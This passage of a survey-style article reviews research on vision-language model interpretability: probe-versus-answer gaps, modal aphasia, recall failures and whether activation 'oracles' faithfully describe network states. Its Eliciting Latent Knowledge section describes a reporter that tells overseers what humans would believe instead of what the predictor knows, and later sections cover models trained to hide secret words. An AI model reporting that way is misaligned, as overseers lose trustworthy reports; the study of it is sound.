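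The index is 0 if the answer probabilities don't change. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.90 and the probability of "no" rises by the same amount, the index is about 0.017. Zhang calls values below 0.05 insensitive. Across six models and three tests of perception, between 40 and 97 per cent of samples were insensitive.

To test whether the encoders represented the blur, Zhang took 83 samples that were insensitive for one of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B. Linear probes on the six models' encoders distinguished blurred from clean pictures with 0.72 to 0.79 accuracy, while the models' most likely token changed in only 2 to 11 per cent of cases. Zhang reports a difference of 0.66 to 0.71 between these two figures for every model.

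This number is probably inflated, because Zhang chose samples on which Qwen3-VL's output had hardly changed. That guaranteed a low rate of changed answers for Qwen3-VL. It also made a low rate likely for the others, because the six models tended to be insensitive to the same samples.

The subtraction also mixes two scales, because a probe that guesses between "blurred" and "clean" is right half the time, while a model unaffected by the blur changes none of its answers. Qwen3-VL's probe accuracy of 0.734 is what a probe would score if it recognised the blur in 47 per cent of cases and guessed in the rest. Correcting for guessing in this way would reduce the gap for Qwen3-VL from 0.71 to 0.44, and the gaps for the six models would range from 0.38 to 0.47.

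An unchanged answer isn't necessarily a mistake, since a blurred spoon may still be recognisable as a spoon. On POPE, a test that asks whether an object is present, Qwen3-VL answered 89.5 per cent of its least sensitive fifth of samples correctly and all of its most sensitive fifth, so insensitivity was a warning sign there. The pattern was reversed on the MMVP test, where it answered 85.0 per cent of the least sensitive fifth correctly and 75.0 per cent of the most sensitive.

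A better test alters the picture so that the correct answer changes. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) did this with classic visual illusions and found that many models kept their original answer. A model that has learned from text that two lines in a famous illusion are equally long may repeat this even after someone changes the length of one.

### What the probe reads and what the answer uses

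In *Seen but Unsaid*, Zhaoning Zhang (2026) examined the point-matching task more closely. The encoders in these systems process each picture separately, so their vectors describe the points but don't specify which ones match. A readout that compares the vectors at the marked points does the matching itself. It is also given the locations of the points, which the answering model has to work out.

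One version of the task used abstract squiggles, with exact copies of the same shapes in both pictures. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 41 per cent of these questions correctly, while a readout at the marked regions scored 100 per cent. But a readout directly after the encoder scored almost as well, because the two copies had identical pixels. The 59-point gap therefore mostly reflects how easy it is to compare identical patches when their locations are given.

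To make the test fairer, Zhang trained a probe only on the activations at the position where the model produces its answer, and it scored 64 per cent. Zhang also corrected the model's answers for any preference for particular letters, such as choosing A too often. The probe still scored 21 points higher than the model. So the result of the comparison reaches the answer position in many cases where the model picks the wrong letter.

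Zhang then tested whether the model uses the information this probe decodes, by removing the relevant part of the activations or making it two or four times as strong. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points. Pushing the same activations directly towards a different letter did change some answers, though only about 3 per cent on the squiggles. The probe seems to have found a correct answer that the model doesn't use. This isn't conclusive, however, because it is a null result from edits at a single layer.

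On photographs, the probe at the answer position mostly stopped finding correct answers that the models did not report. The harder task was to match the same part on two different objects, such as corresponding points on two animals. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 46.0 per cent correctly after the letter correction, and the probe scored 43.3 per cent. The probe did not outscore the answers of two other open models, Gemma-3-12B and InternVL3.5-8B, on this task either. The readout at the marked regions beat the answer-position probe by 14 to 26 points, depending on the model. The visual tokens contained enough information to match the points, but the language model had not matched them.

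The same reporting gap can therefore have two causes. With exact copies, the model often computes the match but doesn't use it in its answer, whereas with parts of different objects, it doesn't compute the match at all.

*VLMs Need Words* (2026) offers another explanation for the gap, that these models do best when they can translate what they have to find into a familiar word. Zhang's results are a problem for this explanation. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the gap at the answer position differed by only 1.8 points between squiggles and shapes with ordinary names. Names raised both the probe's score and the model's. The model could also name the reference shape and pick the letter of a named shape, but it answered the combined question correctly in only 63 per cent of cases. Doing the two steps in sequence should have given about 82 per cent.

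### Language models that repair weak features

The language model can also add something that the encoder failed to supply. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, studied parts of animals and people, such as a cat's tail. A patch of fur is hard to identify without the rest of the cat, so the system has to combine information from several patches. They applied the logit lens to the visual tokens that covered each part and looked up the rank of the correct word:

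score = 1 − log(rank) / log(vocabulary size)

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a score of 0.8 means the word ranked about eighth. The models' average scores were around 0.8 or higher.

They then blocked attention between the patches of the part and the rest of the picture. Blocking it only in the language model made little difference, so CLIP had normally already combined most of the information across patches. Blocking it in both networks lowered the scores sharply. Blocking it only in CLIP left the scores much closer to normal, most clearly in the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, so the language model had evidently combined the patches itself.

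The larger LLaVA-1.5 recovered almost completely when Takishita and colleagues blocked attention in the last six of CLIP's 24 layers. It recovered less as they blocked more layers, but blocking the last 18 was about as harmful as blocking all 24. They infer that the language model can't replace what the first six layers do. Leaving those six intact made almost no difference, though, so it seems to be the middle layers that the language model can't replace.

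This finding is compatible with a large reporting gap. Takishita and colleagues damaged the encoder to reveal the compensation, and the language model contributed little when the encoder worked normally. They also measured how easily a word can be read from the visual tokens, but Zhang's experiment shows that information can be readable without affecting the answer. Compensation matters, however, for the fourth criterion, that the knowledge belongs to the perception network. If the system correctly names a bird's bill, the language model may have inferred this from the surrounding patches.

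LLaVA's language model could identify the same parts from CLIP's vectors, but CLIP's own text encoder did this poorly. Some of CLIP's apparent blindness may therefore come from its text encoder, at least in tests that rely on matching pictures with phrases.

### What narrows the gap

The most effective remedies train the language model, and even a little training can help. Zhaoning Zhang found 16 to 32 attention heads that carry information from the first picture to the second picture's tokens. Training only these heads on 2,000 examples changed about 0.02 per cent of the model's weights. The table compares this with other remedies.

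| Remedy | Model and test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with 34 billion weights instead of 7 billion | LLaVA-NeXT, dog breeds | 31.0 | 49.4 |
| Instruction to attend to the evidence | Qwen2.5-VL-32B, reading text in pictures | 69.3 | 69.0 |
| Darkening the rest of the picture | Qwen2.5-VL-32B, reading text in pictures | 69.3 | 75.8 |
| Training the 32 comparison heads | Qwen3-VL-8B, matching object parts | 43.0 | 71.2 |
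| Training 32 random heads in the same layers | Qwen3-VL-8B, matching object parts | 43.0 | 67.7 |
| A similar amount of training spread over all layers | Qwen3-VL-8B, matching object parts | 43.0 | 79.2 |

Training random heads produced most of the same improvement, so the choice of heads accounted for only a few points of it. As a side effect, training the comparison heads lowered accuracy on squiggles from 52.6 to 36.6 per cent in InternVL3.5-8B but raised it in Qwen3-VL-8B.

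*VLMs Need Words* compared teaching a model made-up names for unfamiliar shapes with training it directly on the matching task. Learning the names narrowed the gap by giving the model words to match, while direct training improved the visual comparison itself. Direct training seems better for details that people rarely name, such as the exact curve of a bird's bill.

These gains support the claim that the encoder's vectors already contained the necessary information, at least where the encoder stayed frozen, as it did in Zhang's experiment. They don't show that the language model could have reported it without this training. In the matching task, training taught the model to make a comparison it mostly hadn't been making.

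It is unclear whether the gap is closing as models improve. On exact copies, Zhang found that it grew from 2 to 4 billion weights in the Qwen3-VL models and shrank from 8 to 32 billion. On photographs, it changed little with size. All these measurements require access to a model's activations, which is why Chandhok and colleagues left out GPT-4V and Gemini. Outside researchers can measure how often the strongest commercial models answer correctly, but not how much more information their encoders contain.

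## Can stored visual knowledge be put into words?

Someone who knows what the Sydney Opera House looks like can describe it without a photograph. Most of the interfaces described so far need a picture or a recording, and they report on the activations it produces. The network's weights store what it learned in training, but they affect the report only through how the network processes the new input.

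### Present inputs and stored knowledge

In people, declarative memory mainly concerns stored knowledge. *State-Dependent Memory* classifies it as a form of long-term memory, which retains information for days to years. *Cognitive neuroscience perspective on memory* divides declarative memory into memory of personal experiences and memory of facts and concepts, such as the capitals of countries.

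After surgery on his temporal lobes, patient H.M. showed no deficit in perception or reasoning on tests, but his free recall was severely impaired, according to *Evolving perspectives of medial temporal memory function*. He could presumably have described a photograph while looking at it, but this would not have been evidence that his long-term memory worked.

LLaVA can draw on a photograph while describing it, so the description doesn't test stored visual knowledge. To test that, researchers have to withhold the picture and ask, for example, what a sandpiper's bill looks like. But without a picture, LLaVA's encoder passes nothing to the language model, which answers without it.

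Unified multimodal models offer a way around this problem because they generate both pictures and text, using much of the same network for each. If such a model can draw something from its name alone, it must have stored what the thing looks like, and researchers can then ask it to describe the same details in words.

### Drawing posters and describing them

In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT-5 the titles of nine famous films. In separate conversations, they asked for a picture and a written description of each film's original US poster. ChatGPT often refused to draw the posters for copyright reasons, so the researchers supplied a picture of a white wall and asked how the poster would look on it. They checked that ChatGPT did not search the web.

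Claude Opus 4.1 compared each description and picture with the original poster, listed requirements and graded both against them. The researchers repeated this three times and checked the results by hand. The descriptions failed 45 per cent of the requirements, and the pictures failed about 6 per cent. For the second Harry Potter film, the picture was almost entirely correct, but the description gave Harry a wand instead of a sword and added Dumbledore, Snape, Draco Malfoy and a phoenix, none of which are on the poster. Aerni and colleagues call this gap modal aphasia, after the medical term for an inability to produce or understand language.

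The descriptions contained about 95 per cent of the major fabrications on the lists, and the pictures contained none. The 95 per cent figure overstates the problem, because the lists included only fabrications that the judge had already found in one of the outputs. These entries also raise the overall error rate for text. But even without them, in the one grading run that the researchers list in full, the descriptions failed 43 of the remaining 122 requirements (35 per cent), and the pictures failed 6 (5 per cent).

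ChatGPT-5 was the only commercial system in the test, because Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Grok could not draw the posters accurately. ChatGPT-5's architecture is unknown. If a separate network does the drawing, the part that writes the description may never have stored the poster. Aerni and colleagues think that pictures and text probably share a representation, since ChatGPT can edit pictures accurately over several messages, but outsiders can't check this.

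### Teaching a model new faces

Aerni and colleagues avoided this uncertainty in controlled experiments on two open models, Janus-Pro with 7 billion weights and Harmon with 1.5 billion. They trained only the language model inside each one, so everything it learned had to be stored there.

In the first experiment, the models learned to draw 600 artificial portraits from invented names such as "Halsey Welson". The portraits covered every combination of four eye colours, six hair colours, five hairstyles and five options for accessories. The trained models drew the right features for most names. When they had to choose the same features from a list, their accuracy was about a third as high and barely better than the score of around 20 per cent expected from guessing. The features a model drew most accurately were not consistently the ones it described best.

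Because the models might simply have memorised 600 pictures, the second experiment gave invented names to individual properties, such as "leamasifer" for a triangle. The 840 pictures covered every combination of seven shapes, four positions, six colours and five background patterns, and the models trained on 80 per cent of them. Both models also drew the remaining combinations accurately, so they had learned what each word meant for a drawing. Janus-Pro put the shape in the right place in about 97 per cent of its pictures, but when it had to say which position a word meant, it scored below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. For shapes, it scored about 23 per cent, against 14 per cent for guessing.

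Harmon is generally poor at answering text questions, but it did clearly better than chance when the prompt itself described the face. Weak language skills therefore can't explain the whole gap.

Aerni and colleagues argue that no single architecture or training choice explains modal aphasia. Janus-Pro generates a picture as a sequence of discrete tokens, while Harmon fills in masked parts of it over several steps, and the two were trained differently. Both show the effect, as does ChatGPT-5. Separate storage can't explain the effect in the open models either, because only the language model was being trained.

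In all the controlled experiments, however, the invented names appeared only in requests for pictures, so nothing in training rewarded the models for explaining the names in words. Aerni and colleagues compare the effect to the reversal curse, in which a language model that has learned "A is B" fails to answer questions about "B is A". They also point out that websites are more likely to show a film's poster next to its title than to describe the poster. The experiments therefore support only the narrower conclusion that learning to draw something does not by itself teach these models to describe it.

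### Later tests and partial remedies

Li, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?*, found a similar gap in three other unified models. They invented 350 facts, such as the number on a fictional player's shirt, with 50 in each of seven categories. The training captions named the player, but the number appeared only in the pictures.

They then tried two remedies on half of the facts and tested the models on the other half. The first added written questions and answers. The second also added examples in which the model draws the object, looks at the drawing and then answers. The table shows average accuracy; guessing would score 16.0%.

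| | BAGEL | GLM-Omni | SenseNova-U1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing, no remedy | 31.4 | 54.0 | 61.1 |
| Answer in words, no remedy | 8.9 | 14.6 | 20.0 |
| Answer in words, after written examples | 15.4 | 12.6 | 28.0 |
| Answer in words, after examples with drawings | 17.1 | 26.9 | 28.6 |
| The same model, drawing before it answers | 20.6 | 41.1 | 34.9 |

Li and colleagues have thin evidence for their conclusion that some knowledge passes directly from drawing to language. Without a remedy, only SenseNova-U1 beat guessing on average, and most of its lead came from questions about which of two countries is larger on a map. The model got 34 of those 50 questions right, where guessing would give 25. It drew the right shirt number in 88 per cent of cases but never gave it in words.

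The remedies helped unevenly. All three models still scored zero on shirt numbers and book titles when they answered directly in words, although they had learned from written examples to answer at least 72 per cent of such questions about the entities in those examples.

Aerni and colleagues had suggested letting models draw as part of their reasoning. When they told ChatGPT-5 to visualise a poster before describing it, the descriptions were still much worse than the pictures, but ChatGPT-5 couldn't generate a picture while reasoning. Li and colleagues' models could, and their accuracy on shirt numbers rose from zero to 4, 36 and 20 per cent. This works around modal aphasia without removing it, because once the model has drawn the shirt, it can read the number from the picture.

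Training on pictures and text together from the start may not be enough to let a model put its visual knowledge into words. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) describes experiments that kept the amount of language or picture-understanding data fixed and increased training in picture generation. The extra training had little effect on either ability, while adding language data improved both picture understanding and picture generation. These were general tests, though, and did not check whether a model could describe a particular thing it had learned to draw.

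### Recognising first, recalling second

Suppose a user shows a vision-language model a photograph of the Sydney Opera House and asks who designed it. The model has to recognise the building and then recall that its architect was Jørn Utzon, a fact its language model most likely learned from text. The question is whether the model can recall from a picture what it would easily recall from a name.

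Stored visual knowledge often can't be put into words. Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, found that accuracy dropped by up to 18 per cent when a model saw a picture of the subject instead of reading a description of it. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, tested 14 models with 7 to 124 billion weights. They first asked each model to identify the subject of a picture and discarded the question if the model was wrong. They then compared the model's answers to 1,000 factual questions with those of the text-only language model it was built from, which was given the subject's name.

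The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the models. In the last column, the vision-language model reasons in writing before it answers.

| Model | Text-only, given the name | Given the picture | Given the picture, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30 | 19 | 18 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44 | 28 | 37 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41 | 23 | 28 |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 68 | 56 | 71 |
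| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30 | 28 | 43 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49 | 53 | 56 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40 | 40 | 46 |

Eleven of the 14 models did worse with a picture, though some differences were small enough to be due to chance. The exceptions were Qwen2.5-VL-72B and two Gemma 3 models. Venhoff and colleagues attribute Qwen's result to tuning on more than 4 trillion tokens of multimodal data. The Gemma models were trained on both pictures and text from the start.

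When a language model reads a name, its early layers add facts associated with that name. One proposed explanation is that a vision-language model may recognise the subject of an image only in its middle layers, after the layers that would add those facts have already run.

Venhoff and colleagues looked for the layers involved by adding noise to the name or to the visual tokens and estimating how much each layer contributed to the change in the prediction, much as Yamamoto and colleagues did for the components of a diffusion model. In the text-only models, early layers mattered at the position of the name, and middle to late layers mattered at the last position before the answer. When given a picture, the three LLaVA models they studied used only the middle to late layers, while Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B used both groups.

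Probes gave similar results. Venhoff and colleagues trained one for each layer to identify which of 50 kinds of object was in a photograph from the activations at the question's words. Accuracy was poor until the middle to late layers in the LLaVA models, but high throughout in Gemma and Qwen. These probes show when information about the object reaches the question, though the visual tokens may carry it earlier. Krojer and colleagues found that visual tokens can resemble processed words as soon as they enter the language model.

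Venhoff and colleagues also tried to repair the LLaVA models. They chose questions that the text-only model had answered correctly and the vision-language model had not, then copied the outputs of the text-only model's early layers into the vision-language model. This corrected 35 per cent of the answers on average, compared with 16 per cent when they copied the outputs to random positions. But the copied outputs came from a model that had read the name, so they may already have contained the missing fact. The result shows that the later layers can use what the early layers normally supply, but it is weaker evidence that the fact was missing because of late recognition.

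Another repair tests the timing more directly by feeding the vision-language model's activations from later layers back into earlier ones, which gives the early layers a second chance to recall the fact. This corrected only 13 per cent of the answers, fewer than copying to random positions did. Perhaps the early layers can't use activations in that form, but we would expect a larger effect if timing were the whole problem.

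Reasoning in writing is a simpler remedy, since the model can write down the building's name and then read it like any other text. With it, Pixtral-Large scored almost as well as its text-only counterpart, which scored 72 per cent when it also reasoned first. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 15 points even though it had been only two points behind its counterpart, so writing must help in other ways too.

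### Failing to see or failing to know

Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, use a series of checks to sort wrong answers by where they arise. For the Opera House, the checks would separate these cases:

| Failure | Where it arises | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Poor picture | The photograph | The model recognises the building in a clear photograph but not in this one |
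| Unknown entity | The encoder, the connector or the language model | The model can't reliably confirm the building's name, even with a clear photograph |
| Unrecallable fact | Between recognition and recall | The model recognises the building and answers "Utzon" only when the question names it |
| Unknown fact | The language model's stored knowledge | The model gets the architect wrong even when the question names the building |

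Modal aphasia would show up only without the photograph. A model might then draw the building's white shells correctly but describe a glass dome.

Vo and colleagues tested four open models on questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings, and on questions about plants and animals. They removed questions that any of the models could answer from a blank picture. The most common failure was usually that the model had not stored the fact, which happened on about 37 per cent of the questions in the first set and 51 to 64 per cent in the second. Facts that were stored but could not be recalled accounted for 14 to 21 per cent of the first set and 13 to 21 per cent of the second. The two-step problem therefore does occur, but it explains fewer errors than missing facts do. The study does not measure how often poor pictures occur naturally, because the researchers created them by adding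 blur, noise and compression.

The recognition check is fairly lenient. A model passes if it accepts the right name and rejects three others drawn at random from the same broad group. It could accept "spoon-billed sandpiper" and reject a heron, an owl and a parrot without being able to tell a sandpiper from a stint. If it then got a question about the species wrong because of poor vision, the checks would attribute the error to its knowledge or recall. Vo and colleagues acknowledge that a model may pass while representing the subject too coarsely, and they treat the labels as practical diagnoses rather than true causes.

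Probes trained to predict the type of failure before the model answered could hardly separate unknown from unrecallable facts, averaging 53.5 on a measure where guessing scored 49.8. Probes were better at predicting whether the model would recognise the subject, scoring 86.7 against 74.5 for guessing.

Even so, choosing repairs based on these predictions raised accuracy by 31 to 39 percentage points. GPT-5 carried out the repairs, for example by restoring a degraded picture or adding the building's name to the question. In most cases, the largest share of the gain came from questions for which GPT-5 supplied relevant facts, so much of the improvement may come from GPT-5's own knowledge. Measuring how much the diagnosis itself contributes would require comparing these results with those from giving every question the same help.

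## Does a description come from the network or from the describer?

When GPT-5 repaired other models' answers in Vo and colleagues' experiment, some of the correct facts probably came from GPT-5 itself. A describer can likewise answer from its own knowledge and habits, or guess from the question.

### Two reporters that fit the same answers

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe a difficult version of this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They imagine a vault that protects a diamond. A powerful neural network, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show. To forecast well, the predictor may have to represent what happens in the vault, including things the camera misses. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the video still looks normal, so the owners want to ask about the diamond itself. They attach a second network, the reporter,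 which takes the predictor's activations and a question and returns an answer. They train it on cases where people know the answer.

Two different kinds of reporter could do well in this training. A direct translator puts into words what the predictor represents about the diamond. A human simulator uses the same activations to work out what a person would believe after watching the video, and reports that instead. Their answers differ only when the video is misleading.

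More labelled examples need not separate them. Let z be the predictor's activations, q a question and a the answer that people supply. Training adjusts the reporter R to lower the average of

loss(R(z, q), a)

When people judge an example correctly, the direct translator and the human simulator both return the human label a, so even a million such examples can't distinguish them. Their answers can differ only on examples that fool people, where a is wrong. If the diamond is gone but people think it is still there, the direct translator correctly answers that it is gone, and training penalises it for disagreeing with a.

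Even if the owners staged some thefts and labelled them correctly, a reporter could fit those labels by simulating a better-informed person, and a real thief might use a trick that nobody had staged. Preferring simple reporters doesn't guarantee one that translates the predictor's own representation of the world either, because that translation might be more complicated than modelling what people believe.

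The conservation group could face a mild version of this. Suppose its encoder separates spoon-billed sandpipers from stints, but the people who write the training answers can't make out the bill tips and write "stint" for both. A describer that reported the encoder's distinction would have a higher loss than one that always wrote "stint".

The experiments below test how a describer can be right, or sound right, without translating anything. These cases are simpler than the vault problem, which none of the experiments reproduces. Most of the experiments involve only language models, because researchers can control what a language model has read and learned. "Target" here means the network whose activations the describer receives.

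### What the input already gives away

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested two describers of language models in *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* One was a decoder trained on the LatentQA questions. The other was Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a model not trained for the task. They use "privileged information" to mean what one can learn only by inspecting a network's internal states, not by prompting it.

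They first used a test from earlier work, in which the describer must complete a fact such as the currency of the United States. As a baseline, they gave the same language model the original text without any activations. The table shows the average share of correct answers across six kinds of fact.

| Target and describer | Trained decoder | Patchscopes | Same model, given the text |
|---|---|---|---|
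| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral, 8 billion weights | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

The trained decoder must have used the activations, since it never received the text. But it did no better than a model that read the text, so its score is no evidence that it conveyed any information from the target network beyond what was in the text.

A describer could get such scores by rebuilding the text from the activations and then answering as any reader would. Bauer and colleagues call this text inversion, and credit Jakkli and colleagues with pointing out the problem. Li and colleagues tested whether it could work by training a separate model to reconstruct the text from Llama's activations at layer 15. A second model then answered from the reconstruction alone. It scored 0.82 on currencies and 0.76 on athletes' sports, while the trained decoder scored 0.79 and 0.84. This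 shows that text inversion is possible, but neither group measured how often describers work this way.

For an image encoder, the equivalent would be a describer that recovers enough of the photograph from the encoder's activations to recognise the bird using the describer's own layers. A large connector and a tuned language model might be able to do this even if the encoder had never grouped birds by species.

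### Facts that the describer lacks

A fairer test needs facts that the target has learned and the describer hasn't. Li and colleagues wrote biographies and interviews of invented people, covering six attributes such as country, favourite food and favourite sport, and trained only the target on them. In the first version, where the attributes fitted stereotypes about each person's name, the trained decoder named the right country in 72 per cent of cases. In the second version, they shuffled the attributes among the people before training the target, and the decoder's score fell to 3 per cent. Its answers matched the stereotypes better than they matched what the target had learned.

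In the third version, the names and the attributes were both made up, and both describers scored zero on all six attributes. They still scored zero in a follow-up experiment in which the trained decoder had first learned from similar biographies. A linear probe on the target's activations averaged 25 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing, so the activations contained at least some of the information. The comparison favours the probe, because it only had to choose among up to ten labels, while the describers had to write out an invented word.

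Other experiments suggest that describers can convey some privileged information. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four oracles on Karvonen and colleagues' task of naming a secret word that the target never writes. Each oracle received activations from the end of a prompt such as "Hint me", and the four oracles' accuracy ranged from 22 to 43 per cent. Without activations, an oracle's input would be the same for all 20 secret words, so it could be right at most 5 per cent of the time. Reconstructing the prompt from the activations wouldn't help either, because a prompt like "Hint me" doesn't reveal the word.

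The two results may be compatible. The secret words were ordinary ones, such as "blue", which the oracles could already produce, and each target was trained heavily on a single word. The invented biographies required the describer to report an unfamiliar combination of names and attributes. Perhaps describers are better at selecting something familiar than at relaying something new. If so, they would have difficulty producing a rare species name even when the encoder represents the species well.

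### What a constant vector contributes

Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, used a language model to describe its own activations. They kept the model frozen and trained only a small adapter,

f(h) = αh + b

where α is a single number and b is a vector that stays the same for every activation h. For Llama-3.1-8B, that makes 4,097 trainable numbers. The adapter learned from pairs of vectors and short written labels.

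With no adapter, the loss on new labels was 4.834. Training α alone lowered it to 4.543, and adding b lowered it to 1.787. The best adapter in the comparison, which was larger, reached 1.619. The share of the total improvement that came from b was therefore

(4.543 − 1.787) / (4.834 − 1.619) = 0.86

or roughly 85 per cent, as Pepper and colleagues put it. A constant vector can't contain anything about a particular activation. When they gave the adapter a vector of zeros, the model wrote generic descriptions in the style of the training labels.

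The loss counts every word of a label, including the standard phrasing that b can supply, so this result is less damaging than it first appears. In another test, the model described activations caused by Wikipedia topics, and a program compared each description with the possible topics. With an adapter of the same form, trained on other topics, the right topic came first in 79.4 per cent of cases, compared with 1.3 per cent without training. A constant vector would have produced the same description every time, so the specific content must have come from the activations. But a large fall in loss, or a description that sounds right, is mainly evidence that the describer has learned what descriptions look like.

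Pepper and colleagues also tried to read unspoken steps of reasoning. Llama can complete "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of" with "Athens" without mentioning Plato. For 91 per cent of 500 such questions, at least one description named the unstated intermediate answer. This count is generous because they generated ten descriptions at every layer and word position. In the cases where the untrained method also succeeded, only 4.26 per cent of the adapter's descriptions contained the name. The describer also has the same knowledge as the target, so an activation that conveys only the title could lead it to write "Plato". These results concern language models only.

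### Blind spots that training creates

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that, for one language model, Qwen3-8B, training an oracle on a network's activations made it worse at reading that network. They made copies of the model that each hid one of five words ("leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book"), then trained a separate oracle on each copy's activations. The table gives results for copies trained only to give hints while avoiding the word.

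| The oracle learned from | Exact word | Word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A copy hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A copy hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

The activations came from the copies' replies, which often contained clues, so all three oracles could have guessed some of the hidden words by reconstructing those replies. But that can't explain why the oracles differed. When a copy hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on the "leaf" copy gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the "moon" oracle did the reverse.

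The hidden word was still present in the oracle's own activations, where linear probes identified it far more often than the one time in five expected from guessing. Undoing the oracle's training in layers 18 to 23 also made the correct word more probable. Training had apparently weakened the path from the representation to the answer.

A likely cause is that the hidden word left a trace in nearly all of the copy's activations, while the training answers did not need to include it. An oracle could then lower its loss by ignoring the trace. Similarly, if every frame from the bird camera shows mud and none of the training answers mentions it, an oracle for images might learn to leave it out. This would be a problem for someone checking whether the classifier relies on the background. However, Bersia and Gaintseva tested only five words, and the differences were smaller when the copies had learned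 to refuse questions about the word.

### Answers given when unsure

Karvonen and colleagues noted that their oracles often answer even when their confidence is low. Torrielli and colleagues tried asking oracles how confident they were, but found that the numbers the oracles gave were useless; one wrote "100" on almost every sample.

They compared this with two other measures. The first asks the same question 20 times, with some randomness, and uses the agreement among the answers:

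confidence = (answers that give the most common word) / 20

The second method gives the oracle all 20 candidate words and calculates the probability the oracle assigns to each. The table shows the chance that a correct answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.50 is no better than a coin toss.

| Oracle | Number it writes | Agreement | Scoring the candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
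| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

In one pair of samples, the target was hiding the word "blue". The oracle gave one correct and one incorrect answer and wrote 100 per cent after both, but the agreement was 75 per cent for the correct answer and 10 per cent for the incorrect one.

A useful confidence score should also be calibrated, meaning that answers with 80 per cent confidence are correct 80 per cent of the time. Agreement differed from actual accuracy by 6 to 18 points on average, depending on the oracle. Using five words with known answers to adjust the randomness usually reduced this gap. But agreement, like TExplain's word counts, can't detect a consistent bias.

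Scoring the candidates also raised accuracy to between 53 and 65 per cent. Most wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 words and gave something generic, such as "secret" or "password". For a third to a half of those samples, the candidate scores picked the right word. So an oracle's written answer can leave out information it has extracted from the activations. Bauer and colleagues found something similar with yes/no questions. On one task, an oracle that mostly answered "No" was only 50 per cent accurate, but the relative scores of "Yes" and "No" ranked the cases correctly 83 per cent of the time.

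The drawback, as with FaithTrace's candidate descriptions, is that somebody has to write the list.

### Confident answers about missing pictures

Vision-language models can also answer without visual evidence. Frozen and MAPL already scored surprisingly well on questions about pictures they could not see. Asadi and colleagues (2026) introduced the term "mirage" for cases where a model is given no picture but answers as though it had seen one.

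In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of the same behaviour when the picture is present. They asked the model each question with and without its picture. They labelled its reply with the picture mirage-like if it gave the same answer in similar words without the picture, and non-mirage-like if it responded that it couldn't answer without the picture. They also reworded each question four times to find pairs with different labels but the same picture and nearly the same question.

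Linear probes on the language model's activations could often distinguish the two. On VQA-RAD, a set of questions about medical scans, the probes were 75 per cent accurate for Ovis2.5-2B and 72 per cent for Qwen3-VL-32B. A simple classifier given only the words of the replies scored 62 and 59 per cent. On MedXpertQA, another medical test, the probe for Ovis beat the classifier by little more than a percentage point.

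Probes that used the difference between activations with and without the picture scored above 95 per cent on VQA-RAD. This score means less than it seems to, because the labels depend on how much the reply changes when the picture is removed, and the activations came partly from the words of the reply. Very different replies usually produce very different activations.

Ben-Levi and colleagues found no signal in the image encoder or the connector. This was to be expected for the matched pairs, because both members of each pair had the same picture and this kind of encoder doesn't receive the question.

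They suggest that mirages have two causes. In some cases, the language model may answer from patterns in the text and ignore the picture. In others, it may form a false visual representation and answer from that. To separate them, they measured how much the question alone helps the model find the correct answer a*:

PHI = log p(a* | question) − log p(a* | "What is the answer?")

If the question raised the probability from 0.25 to 0.50, the value would be 0.69. For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level knowledge, and 0.30 on MedXpertQA. On VQA-RAD it was −0.41, so the text of the questions made the correct answer less likely on average. Yet mirage-like replies were common on VQA-RAD, and almost all the questions that drew them seemed to require the picture. This is compatible with false visual representations but doesn't demonstrate them, and Ben-Levi and colleagues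 present their account as a hypothesis.

The labels are also ambiguous when a model gives the same answer with and without the image. A model asked whether a scan shows pneumonia may answer "no" without the scan because that is usually right, and "no" with the scan because it has found no sign of pneumonia. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* avoids this ambiguity by altering illusions so that the correct answer changes. A model that gives the same answer before and after the change must be wrong at least once.

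### Controls and what they exclude

No single control covers all these problems. The table lists the main ones, with what a good result would exclude.

| Control | What it can exclude | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the activations | Guessing from the question | Effects of receiving any activations at all |
| Shuffle the activations between inputs | Answers that fit any typical input | Rebuilding the input |
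| Use an encoder with random weights | Answers that need no trained encoder | Whether the describer does the recognising |
| Train a blind language model on the same questions | Patterns in the training answers | Rebuilding the input |
| Give the input itself to another model | Rebuilding the input, if the describer does better | Differences in skill between the models |
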